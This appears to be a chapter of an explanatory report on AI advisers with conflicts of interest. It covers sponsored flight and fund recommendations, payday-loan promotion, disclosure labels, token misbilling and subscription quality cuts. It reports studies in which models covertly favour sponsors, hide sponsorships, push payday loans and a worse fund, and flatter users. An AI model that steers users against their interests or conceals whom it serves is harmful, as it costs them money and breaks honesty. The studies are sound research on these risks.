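The flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues show what can happen without a rule like answer independence. The system prompt suggested favouring a sponsor's more expensive flight. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user, choosing the sponsoring airlines at random each time.

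Besides finding that 18 of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, Wu and colleagues found large differences between companies' models:

| Model | Recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

The recommendation also depended on how well off the user seemed from details such as occupation. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of apparently wealthy users and 49% of apparently poor ones. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. It tended to widen when Wu and colleagues let the models reason before answering.

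To separate the user's interest from the company's, they then told the models the user's wealth and the size of the commission, and fitted this equation to the results:

Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra fare / wealth) + γ × commission

Log-odds express a probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit. A model's general tendency to pick the sponsored flight is α, while β and γ measure how strongly its choice responds to the user's cost and to the company's commission in dollars. An extra $700 is 35% of the wealth of someone with $2,000, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000. Most models responded to the user's wealth, and less consistently to the commission. So a company can influence a model with a mild suggestion, without telling it how much money is at stake.

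Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest works less reliably. When Wu and colleagues did this, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned the sponsor's more expensive flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsor's flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had recommended the expensive flight least often in the first experiment, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

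The most worrying result concerned payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high interest. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1% of trials, while the other models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

None of this shows that ChatGPT favours its advertisers, because Wu and colleagues told the models to favour sponsors, which OpenAI says it does not do. The results apply more directly to a travel site that earns commissions and writes its own system prompt, and perhaps to Sponsored Agents. The study tested only prompts, and a company that trained a model to favour sponsors might get a stronger effect.

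The flight tests also depend on the assumption that the cheaper flight is better. A real traveller might pay more for an airline she trusts, and $700 matters less to a rich traveller. But the sponsors were chosen at random, so the expensive airline was no better on average, and it is hard to see why a model working only for the traveller would recommend it so often.

### What users can do about it

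Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments in May on twelve models: two older OpenAI models from the original study and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. The highest rates came from two Qwen models released in 2026, at 81% and 73%, so newer models are not necessarily better. (The leading companies' latest models were not in the test.)

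They also found that the size of the commission hardly mattered. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising it from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate from 10–15% to about 90%.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because another language model judges what each reply recommended. With GPT-4o as the judge, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. With two other judges, the figures for the same replies were 65% and 71%. Using a different judge could easily change a finding that most models exceed 50%, but is less likely to eliminate a difference as large as the one between Grok and Claude.

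Maier and colleagues then added a short instruction to the user's message, and tried four versions.

| Instruction from the user | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

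The last instruction worked best, but in it the user not only asks for a table but also tells the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. A user who can say that has already done most of the adviser's job. The man with the damp wall can't give an equivalent instruction, because he doesn't know whether the cheapest treatment is the right one. Telling the model to disregard sponsors would suit him better, since it requires no knowledge of damp, but he would still have to suspect that there was a sponsor.

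Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to write such instructions is the best remedy they measured. It is cheap, and the instructions worked better than a change to the system prompt. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced its rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table reduced it to zero. But a company that wanted to favour its sponsors could write a firmer system prompt or train the model to resist such instructions, and the experiment didn't test either.

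Maier and colleagues did not test the instructions on the payday loan question. Both OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials of that question, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The count is crude because it includes any reply that contains a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even as a warning. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and estimated that warnings made up less than 2% of the total, but 30 is too few to establish that. Even if a tenth of the replies were warnings, the models would still have promoted payday lenders to people in financial trouble in most trials.

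## An experiment with a chatbot that promotes the worse fund

The tests of sponsored flights and payday loans used fictional travellers and borrowers described in prompts, so they couldn't show whether real people follow such advice. In April and May 2026, Greubel and colleagues asked 2,300 people to choose between two investment funds, and had a chatbot or a human adviser promote one fund or the other to most of them.

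### Why one fund is always better

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. Investors chose a single amount to put into an imaginary share index every period, and the money they didn't invest earned nothing. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

They then chose between two funds that tracked this index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final value. If x is the amount invested per period, the funds pay:

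Fund A = (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth

Fund B = (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Growth depends only on the index and is the same for both funds, so it can't change which one pays more. The two funds pay the same when x is 66.7. Fund A is better for anyone who invests less than that, and fund B is better for anyone who invests more.

| Invested per period | Index | Fund A pays | Fund B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
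| 40 | Rises every time | 573 | 547 |
| 40 | Falls every time | 146 | 139 |
| 100 | Rises every time | 1,479 | 1,512 |
| 100 | Falls every time | 376 | 385 |

For each investor, one of the funds is therefore a dominated product, like the worse of the two Microsoft bonds, and identifying it doesn't require knowing the investor's attitude to risk. Investors chose x before they saw the exact fees, so advice could affect only their choice of fund.

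Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. Of those who invested 67 or more, 87.7% correctly chose fund B, but so did 71.9% of those who invested less, for whom it was the worse fund. Most people, including many who chose correctly, seem to have used a rule of thumb and picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, however much they had invested.

### How far the advisers moved people

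The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave it each investor's amount and both funds' fees, and told it to promote one fund, chosen at random, without disclosing that it was doing so. When they instead asked it to identify the better fund, it was right in 99% of 1,000 trial cases. Its bad advice therefore came from the instruction to promote a fund, not from poor arithmetic.

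This chatbot was presented to some investors as a neutral AI adviser and to others as their bank's chatbot. In the bank version, another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. A third group chatted with a lay participant who could earn the same £2.50, and a smaller group chatted with people who said they worked as financial advisers. The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund. Without advice, that share was 63.7%.

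| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot shifted choices towards the better fund by 9.9 points more than lay advisers did, and towards the worse fund by 13.6 points more.

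The chatbot's lead over professionals is much less certain. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and the difference when both promoted the worse fund could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that a cheap chatbot persuades about as well as a professional. A bank can also offer the chatbot to all its customers at once.

A bank's chatbot will sometimes promote the better fund, but on these figures, the neutral chatbot beats no advice only if it does so at least 55% of the time. A company that promotes whichever fund earns it the most has no particular reason to promote the better one that often.

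The chatbots also led many people who would have chosen well alone to choose the wrong fund. Among those who invested 67 or more, the share choosing correctly fell from 87.7% to about 48% when either chatbot promoted the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues therefore doubt that financial literacy is enough protection. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, since some of these investors had probably followed a rule of thumb that happened to suit them.

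The chatbot did better than the lay advisers even though it sent about as many messages and relied mostly on the same argument, the fees. When the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, the chatbot averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the human advisers 4.7. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in success. A model is not an ideal judge of its own conversations, but a rival company's model gave similar results. Investors also knew whether they were talking to an AI, and may have trusted an AI more with calculations. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports that people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a professional's, even though most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser.

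### Disclosing the conflict

Greubel and colleagues told investors that the bank's bonus depended on the choice of fund, and expected them to discount the advice of the bank's chatbot. They detected no difference. But investors didn't know which fund earned the bank its bonus, so a suspicious investor couldn't tell which way to correct for it. The bank's name may also have increased trust, offsetting some of the trust lost because of the bonus.

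Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a more specific disclosure. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or one of five chatbots. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored".

| How readers chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page that lists sponsored books first | 22.4% |
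| Chatbot that lists them first but describes them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promotes them | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promotes them and hides its intent | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. The true effect of the labels could be as large as about 12 percentage points, but even then sponsored books would have done far better than on the search page. Most readers who saw the labels still failed to identify which books the chatbot had favoured.

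No book was a wrong choice, however, and readers who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. The study shows that chatbots can redirect people's choices despite a label, and the fund experiment shows that this can lead people to choose badly.

A fuller disclosure worked better in an experiment on politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label and 13.1 points with a label saying the content was AI-generated. It rose only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

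An equivalent notice from the bank would tell the investor that the chatbot has instructions to recommend fund A and to hide this, which few banks would volunteer. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A notice that quotes an order to conceal comes close to that level of clarity, but the chatbot in this experiment still kept half of its persuasive effect.

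### When disclosure makes advice worse

With human advisers, disclosure can also change the advice itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely sent the students suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate, and others if it was too high. The average jar held $18.16. The results below come from Daylian Cain's doctoral dissertation.

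| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Student's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Student's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Student's pay per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4, but the gap between their suggestions and the students' estimates widened by only about $2.50. The students' average estimate was almost exactly right, by luck, but individual estimates were so scattered that the typical error grew. Students earned less with disclosure and advisers earned more, though neither difference was quite statistically significant.

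Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the inflated advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount what they say, or they may feel that misleading a client is more acceptable once the client has been warned, which the researchers call *moral licensing*. But Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure.

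Adding a label above the conversation doesn't change a chatbot's instructions. In the eBook experiment, the models used much the same persuasive techniques with and without the labels. If moral licensing matters for AI advice, it probably affects the people who write the system prompt. They may feel free to instruct the chatbot to be pushier once there is a label, but none of these experiments tested that.

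### Why warnings may fail

Someone who learns of a conflict of interest still has to work out how much it has changed the advice. To know whether to ignore the chatbot, the investor who hears that the bank may earn a bonus would need to redo the fee calculation, which people who need advice can't do themselves.

People also find it hard to disregard a number once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment in which students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the figures, and the warnings had no significant effect.

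A "Sponsored" label on one book also doesn't show readers that the chatbot has undersold the other four. In the eBook experiment, the techniques most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly.

People can believe a warning and still follow the advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less. But the warning did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise.

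Disclosing a conflict of interest can fail to protect people because they don't want to insult the adviser by refusing the advice. This should matter less with AI, since a saver who ignores a chatbot insults nobody. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which some advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Of the people who received this bad advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the conflict and 81% followed it when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made them trust the advice less, but they felt awkward about refusing it because that would imply that the adviser was corrupt.

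### How far the results apply

Under the fee formulas, choosing the wrong fund cost the investors less than 9p on average, so following the chatbot may have been a sensible way to save effort. People would presumably check more carefully before investing $10,000. But real fee differences, as in the pension example, also look small, which is partly why people overlook them.

Every investor with an adviser also had to send it at least one message, so the experiment measures the effect on people who consult a chatbot, not on everyone a bank offers one to. Those groups can differ, since most of the German brokerage's customers who were offered free advice turned it down. Whether people raise the subject also matters over longer use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a chatbot that argued covertly against people's views on a universal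 basic income whenever the subject came up. It had little effect because the subject rarely came up, whereas a saver who asks which fund to buy raises it herself. A single openly persuasive conversation was very effective.

Greubel and colleagues tested only GPT-5 mini, and limited it to three short sentences per reply. The five models in the eBook experiment were about equally persuasive, which suggests that the result isn't specific to GPT-5 mini. Some models may be less likely to promote a bad product, though, as in the payday loan test.

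The experiment also gave nobody a second adviser, while a real saver can ask another chatbot the same question in seconds. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave biased advice less weight when they also had unbiased advice, but only if they knew which adviser had the conflict of interest, the bias was obvious, and both pieces of advice arrived together. A second chatbot with its own sponsor wouldn't meet these conditions.

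### What the researchers want regulators to do

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Greubel and colleagues point out that this disclosure doesn't reveal whose interests the AI serves. People may also already know they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of participants knew they had talked to a chatbot, even without a label.

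Greubel and colleagues would rely more on rules about the advice itself. EU law already bars investment firms from rewarding staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. The researchers want regulators to make clear that a similar limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product. They also propose a *dominance screen*. If two available products offer the same benefits, but one sometimes pays less than the other and never pays more, a firm could recommend the worse one only if it documented a reason specific to the client. Firms would record their recommendations and the alternatives they considered so that auditors could check them.

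They suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could also trigger a review. Investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is real, but a company that saw only the lower rating would have little reason to suspect that its chatbot was misleading most of its customers.

The dominance screen is a better check, but it covers few products and would have applied to fewer than 5% of the bonds in Egan's working paper. For other products, an auditor could remove the instruction to promote a product, put customers' questions to the same model again, and investigate the cases where its recommendation changed.

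## AI paid by the token or by subscription

The provider of a chatbot with no sponsor has no reason to promote one fund over another. It earns money from users, by charging either for each *token* or a monthly fee. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and language models write one token at a time. Token prices mostly apply to companies that build a model into their own products, while people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly usually pay a subscription or nothing. Either way, the provider earns the same whether the user's decision turns out well or badly. But charging by the token gives the provider a reason to have the model do more work, whereas a provider paid by subscription keeps more of the fee when the model does less.

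### The price of a conversation

Suppose the woman choosing between two pension funds asks a chatbot several questions. The model reads 10,000 tokens in total, counting the earlier messages it rereads with each question, and writes 5,000, including reasoning she never sees. The table shows the cost at the prices that OpenAI lists for its GPT-6 models and Anthropic (2026) lists for Claude Fable 5.2.

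| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | This conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | 35 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 28 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | 7 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.35 cents |

If the chatbot recommends the more expensive fund, she will have $7,600 less after 30 years. The 35 cents for Astra is less than a twenty-thousandth of that, so a full refund would recover almost none of her loss. If she paid $20 a month and had ten such conversations each month, each would cost $2, still under 0.03% of the loss. A human adviser's 1% fee would cost her $100 a year.

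The low price lets people without an adviser ask for advice. But a provider that earns 35 cents from advising on a decision worth thousands of dollars has very little financial stake in the answer.

### Longer answers and hidden reasoning

If Astra wrote 10,000 tokens for her instead of 5,000, OpenAI would earn another 25 cents. The extra tokens might be careful analysis or padding, and she can't check which if they are hidden reasoning.

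Competition doesn't necessarily stop a provider from selling too much reasoning. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two providers compete on tasks such as diagnosing patients from their records. Both charge 25% more than their costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The table shows what the better provider can offer.

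| Better provider | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Value to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| User's benefit after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |

The rival's best offer leaves the user with a benefit of only about 38 cents, so the better provider wins the customer whether it uses more reasoning or less. It chooses more, which quadruples its profit and halves the user's benefit. In experiments with open models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that such a market was up to 19% inefficient, measured by the combined benefit to users and providers.

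For advice on large decisions, though, this incentive may do little harm. The example depends on accuracy being worth only 2 cents a percentage point. With $7,600 at stake, a point is worth about $76, so the woman should be willing to pay another 94 cents for twenty points. Payment by the token suits her if the extra reasoning makes the answer more accurate.

But providers can also add length that contributes almost nothing. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways for a provider to lengthen answers secretly. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. The researchers then checked 15 third-party services that sell access to GPT models and found signs of lengthening in seven. This doesn't prove that the seven were cheating, because the researchers couldn't see how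 the services were set up, and an honest instruction to answer thoroughly might produce the same signs.

### Charging for tokens the model never wrote

A provider can also charge for more tokens for the same answer, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and doubles the price. The user sees only the word, so they can't tell how the model split it.

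Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of by the token. To keep its average profit margin, a provider would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. If a token averages four characters, $50 per million tokens becomes $12.50 per million characters.

| How the provider reports "Damascus" | Price by the token | Price by the character |
|---|---|---|
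| Two tokens (the truth) | 0.01 cents | 0.01 cents |
| Four tokens | 0.02 cents | 0.01 cents |
| Eight single letters | 0.04 cents | 0.01 cents |

If the bill is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only pricing by the character removes the provider's gain from misreporting. A provider can always claim that the model wrote a word letter by letter. To make that claim unprofitable, "Damascus" has to cost the same as its eight letters bought separately, and every other token has to cost the same as its own characters. The price of any text is then the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters cost the same, the price is proportional to the text's length.

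Charging by the character would make providers' profits vary more from answer to answer, since their costs still depend on tokens. In a test with a small Llama model and an average margin of 20%, the provider made a profit on 92.4% of answers. The unprofitable answers tended to be in languages other than English, which need more tokens for the same number of characters. Charging by the character also would not stop a provider from making answers longer.

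How much a dishonest provider could overcharge depends on what it has to reveal. If it had to publish the probability of each token, a user could challenge a way of splitting the text into tokens that the model would never have produced. Finding the believable split with the most tokens is then too hard to do reliably. But Artola Velasco and colleagues found a shortcut. The provider splits a few tokens further, checks whether the result is believable, and reports the original tokens if it isn't. With the small Llama model, this raised the bill by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from the most likely tokens making up 99% of the probability. The figure was 1.8% at a 95% cutoff and 0.28% at 90%. The shortcut worked when the model was set to give unusually varied answers, which suits creative writing but not pension advice.

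Even the 11.2% would add less than 3 cents to the cost of the woman's conversation, but it would add $112,000 to the annual bill of a company that owes $1 million a year for tokens written.

Competition can make misreporting more tempting. If an honest provider charges $50 per million tokens, a dishonest one can look cheaper by advertising the same model for $40, yet earn as much per answer by reporting 25% more tokens than it used.

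Misreporting tokens would break a provider's own terms of service and could ruin its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries have taken such risks when the incentive was strong, and that many smaller AI providers have little reputation to lose. Their argument is more convincing for small providers than for OpenAI or Google, where a single employee could expose the practice. The evidence of misbilling also concerns smaller firms. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten companies that resell access to other firms' models. Some departed from their announced prices or substituted a different model without telling customers. Chen and colleagues cite billing deviations of up to 62.8% at such companies. A user with enough answers could use the statistical test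 in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) to catch a provider that misreports tokens.

A provider can also openly change how much text a token covers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the price per token but changed how the model splits text, and disclosed that the same input could produce up to 35% more tokens. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, found that costs rose by 12% to 27% except on short prompts (Summerville, *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*). The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports an increase of 37.4% across 483 user submissions. Anthropic said the new method helps the model process text, and that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently overall in an internal coding test. Both claims may be true, but a company that charged by the character would have had to announce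 a price rise to charge more for the same text.

### Subscriptions and the effort setting in Claude Code

Ten conversations a month like the woman's would cost $3.50 at Astra's prices and 70 cents at Sol's. If she pays $20 a month whichever model answers, the provider saves money by using Sol, though less than the $2.80 difference, because these prices include OpenAI's profit. The provider can also save by having the same model reason less.

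Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that subscriptions can encourage providers to settle for lower quality in this way. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which got worse at complex engineering tasks in early 2026. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two changes: the model now decided how long to think, and Anthropic had set its default effort to medium. Effort also controls how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user, according to Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret the changes as making the service worse for users and raising Anthropic's profits.

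Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a different reason. It says the company lowered the default effort level from high to medium on March 4 because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort and much faster, and subscribers could do more before they reached their usage limits. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and said it had reversed it on April 7 after complaints. It also blamed the quality problems on a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning and on an instruction to write less, which had made its code worse. The company says it never degrades its models intentionally.

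Cherny, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, said that users had been notified of the cut in effort in a message that let them opt out.

The release notes offer some support for each explanation. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7 for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who pay by the token, but that day's entry in its *Changelog* (2026) did not mention the individual Pro and Max plans. Anthropic announced the change for those subscribers about two weeks later, although anyone who had moved to Opus 4.7 already had a higher default. Leaving individual subscribers on medium effort for longer would have saved the company money. But the April 7 entry implies that customers who pay by the token had also been on medium, which reduced what Anthropic earned from them. A company that cared only about profit would have left those customers on high. The complaint about speed was probably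 genuine, and the saving on subscribers probably made it easier to act on.

Users needed a lot of evidence to show what had happened. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) describes a detailed complaint, based on the logs of 6,852 coding sessions, that Claude had gone from reading 6.6 files for every edit to reading 2. The decline began in mid-February, so the lower default introduced on March 4 can't explain all of it. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks about a pension once has no logs to compare and no quick way to test the answer.

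### What keeps a subscriber

A subscription gives the provider a reason to satisfy users, but this helps users only if they stay because the advice is good. The Claude Code episode suggests that results matter to some users, since their complaints led Anthropic to restore high effort. However, Anthropic's account doesn't describe cancellations, so it doesn't show how many users would have left.

The episode also shows how strongly people stick to a default. Most users stayed on the default medium effort setting even after Anthropic added startup notices and made the setting easier to find. Some may have preferred the faster answers, and others may never have thought about it. If many kept the default out of habit, a provider could lower quality for most of its subscribers while letting the few who complain turn it back up.

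There is less evidence on whether pleasing answers keep subscribers. In the experiment with two funds, investors were only a little less satisfied with the chatbot when it promoted the worse fund, but they had no subscription to cancel. A direct test would compare how many subscribers cancel after good, bad and flattering advice. OpenAI and Anthropic know who cancels, but they would need independent experts to judge the advice.

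### When switching punishes bad advice

Providers can reply that users are free to leave, and that a company known for careless answers will lose them to a better one. The figures support this defence when users can recognise a bad answer. Using Sol instead of Astra for one conversation saves the provider at most 28 cents, while losing a subscriber costs it $240 a year. Using Sol therefore loses money if it makes the subscriber even 0.12 percentage points more likely to cancel. Using Sol for all ten conversations a month saves at most $33.60 a year per subscriber, which still loses money if it drives away more than 14% of subscribers.

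Competition has visibly influenced AI companies where customers can check the work. Business customers look at the total bill, so OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as trained to finish tasks in fewer tokens, even though it charges by the token. Anthropic raised the default effort above its old level when it released Opus 4.7, soon after the complaints about Claude Code.

The woman with the pension is in a much weaker position. She would have to discover that the advice was bad early enough for switching to help, and know which other chatbot would do better. Switching may also be hard if her chatbot has her history and is linked to her bank accounts. Even then, it helps only if the rival takes more care, and every company that sells subscriptions saves money by taking less care. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think that paying for computing may remain the norm if providers compete mainly on performance.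 They expect that if a few companies come to dominate, only customers with enough bargaining power will get better terms, and a single subscriber has no such power.

A provider could also vary quality by type of question. It could send a random share of each type to a cheaper model and see which users cancel. People who received broken code would probably leave, so coding questions would go back to the better model. Pension questions would stay with the cheaper one, because the people who asked them would be no more likely to cancel.

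## AI paid by results

*Outcome-based pricing* means that a provider is paid only if an agreed result occurs. If a provider's pay depended on how users' pensions turned out, it could lose money by using a cheaper model for pension questions. Companies that sell customer-service chatbots already charge this way, but it is much harder to arrange for people asking about their own savings.

### How large a bonus has to be

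Suppose careful research costs an adviser $2 per question and raises the chance that the advice succeeds from 50% to 60%. A flat fee of any size gives the adviser no financial reason to do the research, because an adviser who skips it is paid the same and saves $2.

Now suppose the adviser receives a bonus *b* only if the advice succeeds. Let *e* be the cost of care, and let p0 and p1 be the chances of success without and with it. The adviser expects p1 × b − e with care and p0 × b without it, so care is worthwhile when

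b ≥ e / (p1 − p0)

Here the bonus has to be at least $2 / 0.10, or $20, because $2 of effort raises the adviser's chance of earning it by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%. A careful adviser then expects 60% of $20, which is $12, or $10 more than the effort costs. The adviser gets this extra $10 because it can't be fined for failure. A careless adviser would expect $10 from the same bonus, so a careful one has to gain at least that much after the cost of effort.

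| Payment | Adviser keeps, with care | Adviser keeps, without care |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $12 | $10 | $12 |
| $20 for success | $10 | $10 |
| $10 for success, $10 fine for failure | $0 | $0 |

In the last two rows, a slightly larger bonus makes being careful the better choice. The fine also removes the surplus, since the careful adviser expects $6 in bonuses and $4 in fines, which leaves $2, the cost of the research.

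The surplus makes some useful care too expensive. Raising the chance of success by ten percentage points is worth $2 to anyone who values success at more than $20, but a user who has to pay $12 for it benefits only if they value success at more than $120.

The size of the bonus depends largely on how clearly the result shows whether the provider took care. If ten cents of computing is certain to save the woman with $10,000 a further $50 in fees, the provider needs only 0.2% of that saving to cover its cost. But if $2 of research raises the chance of success from 70% to 71%, the bonus must be $200 for the extra percentage point to cover the research, and the provider keeps an average of $140 after paying for it.

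*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can change in response to it, and proposes measuring how much the behaviour changes. With a chatbot, it is the company that would have to respond to the contract, for example by sending pension questions to a better model.

### Paying a provider to use its best model

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. A user who can't see which model wrote an answer can pay according to the answer's quality, but judging quality also costs money.

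In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) looked for the cheapest way to make a provider use the best of three OpenAI models. The user first checks for free whether the answer is longer than 250 characters, and can then pay 30 cents for a human judge to compare it with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that wins is worth $2 to the user.

Under the best contract, the user pays 3 cents for any long answer without checking it. The user sends every short answer to the judge, paying 47 cents if it wins and nothing if it loses. The table shows what the provider earns from each model, calculated from the study's figures.

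| Model | Average value to the user | Average payment | Provider's cost | Provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.17 | 4.5 cents | 0.03 cents | 4.5 cents |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.88 | 4.5 cents | 0.03 cents | 4.5 cents |
| GPT-4o | $1.08 | 5.0 cents | 0.47 cents | 4.6 cents |

The provider does slightly better with GPT-4o, because 5.1% of that model's answers are both short and good, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4o mini. After paying the provider and the judge, the user gains an average of $1.00 per answer.

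Neither check would work as well alone. Judging every answer would cost 30 cents per answer, more than the 20 cents GPT-4o adds over GPT-4o mini. Length alone can't separate the two models, since GPT-4o mini writes long answers slightly more often. A user who pays by length therefore gets GPT-4o mini and gains about 88 cents. The two-stage check raises that gain by 14%, and it is affordable because only 11% of GPT-4o's answers go to the judge.

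The models are old and the $2 value is an assumption, so these numbers are illustrative. When Saig and colleagues repeated the calculation on random resamples of the questions, the two-stage contract beat the simpler ones about 90% of the time, mostly by between 1.5% and 21%. The provider collects about 5 cents for an answer that costs it half a cent, the same kind of surplus as the $10 in the first example.

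In theory, the user could spend almost nothing on checking by inspecting answers rarely and at random, and promising a huge payment for each inspected answer that passes. But no user could afford those payments, and a risk-averse provider would refuse the terms.

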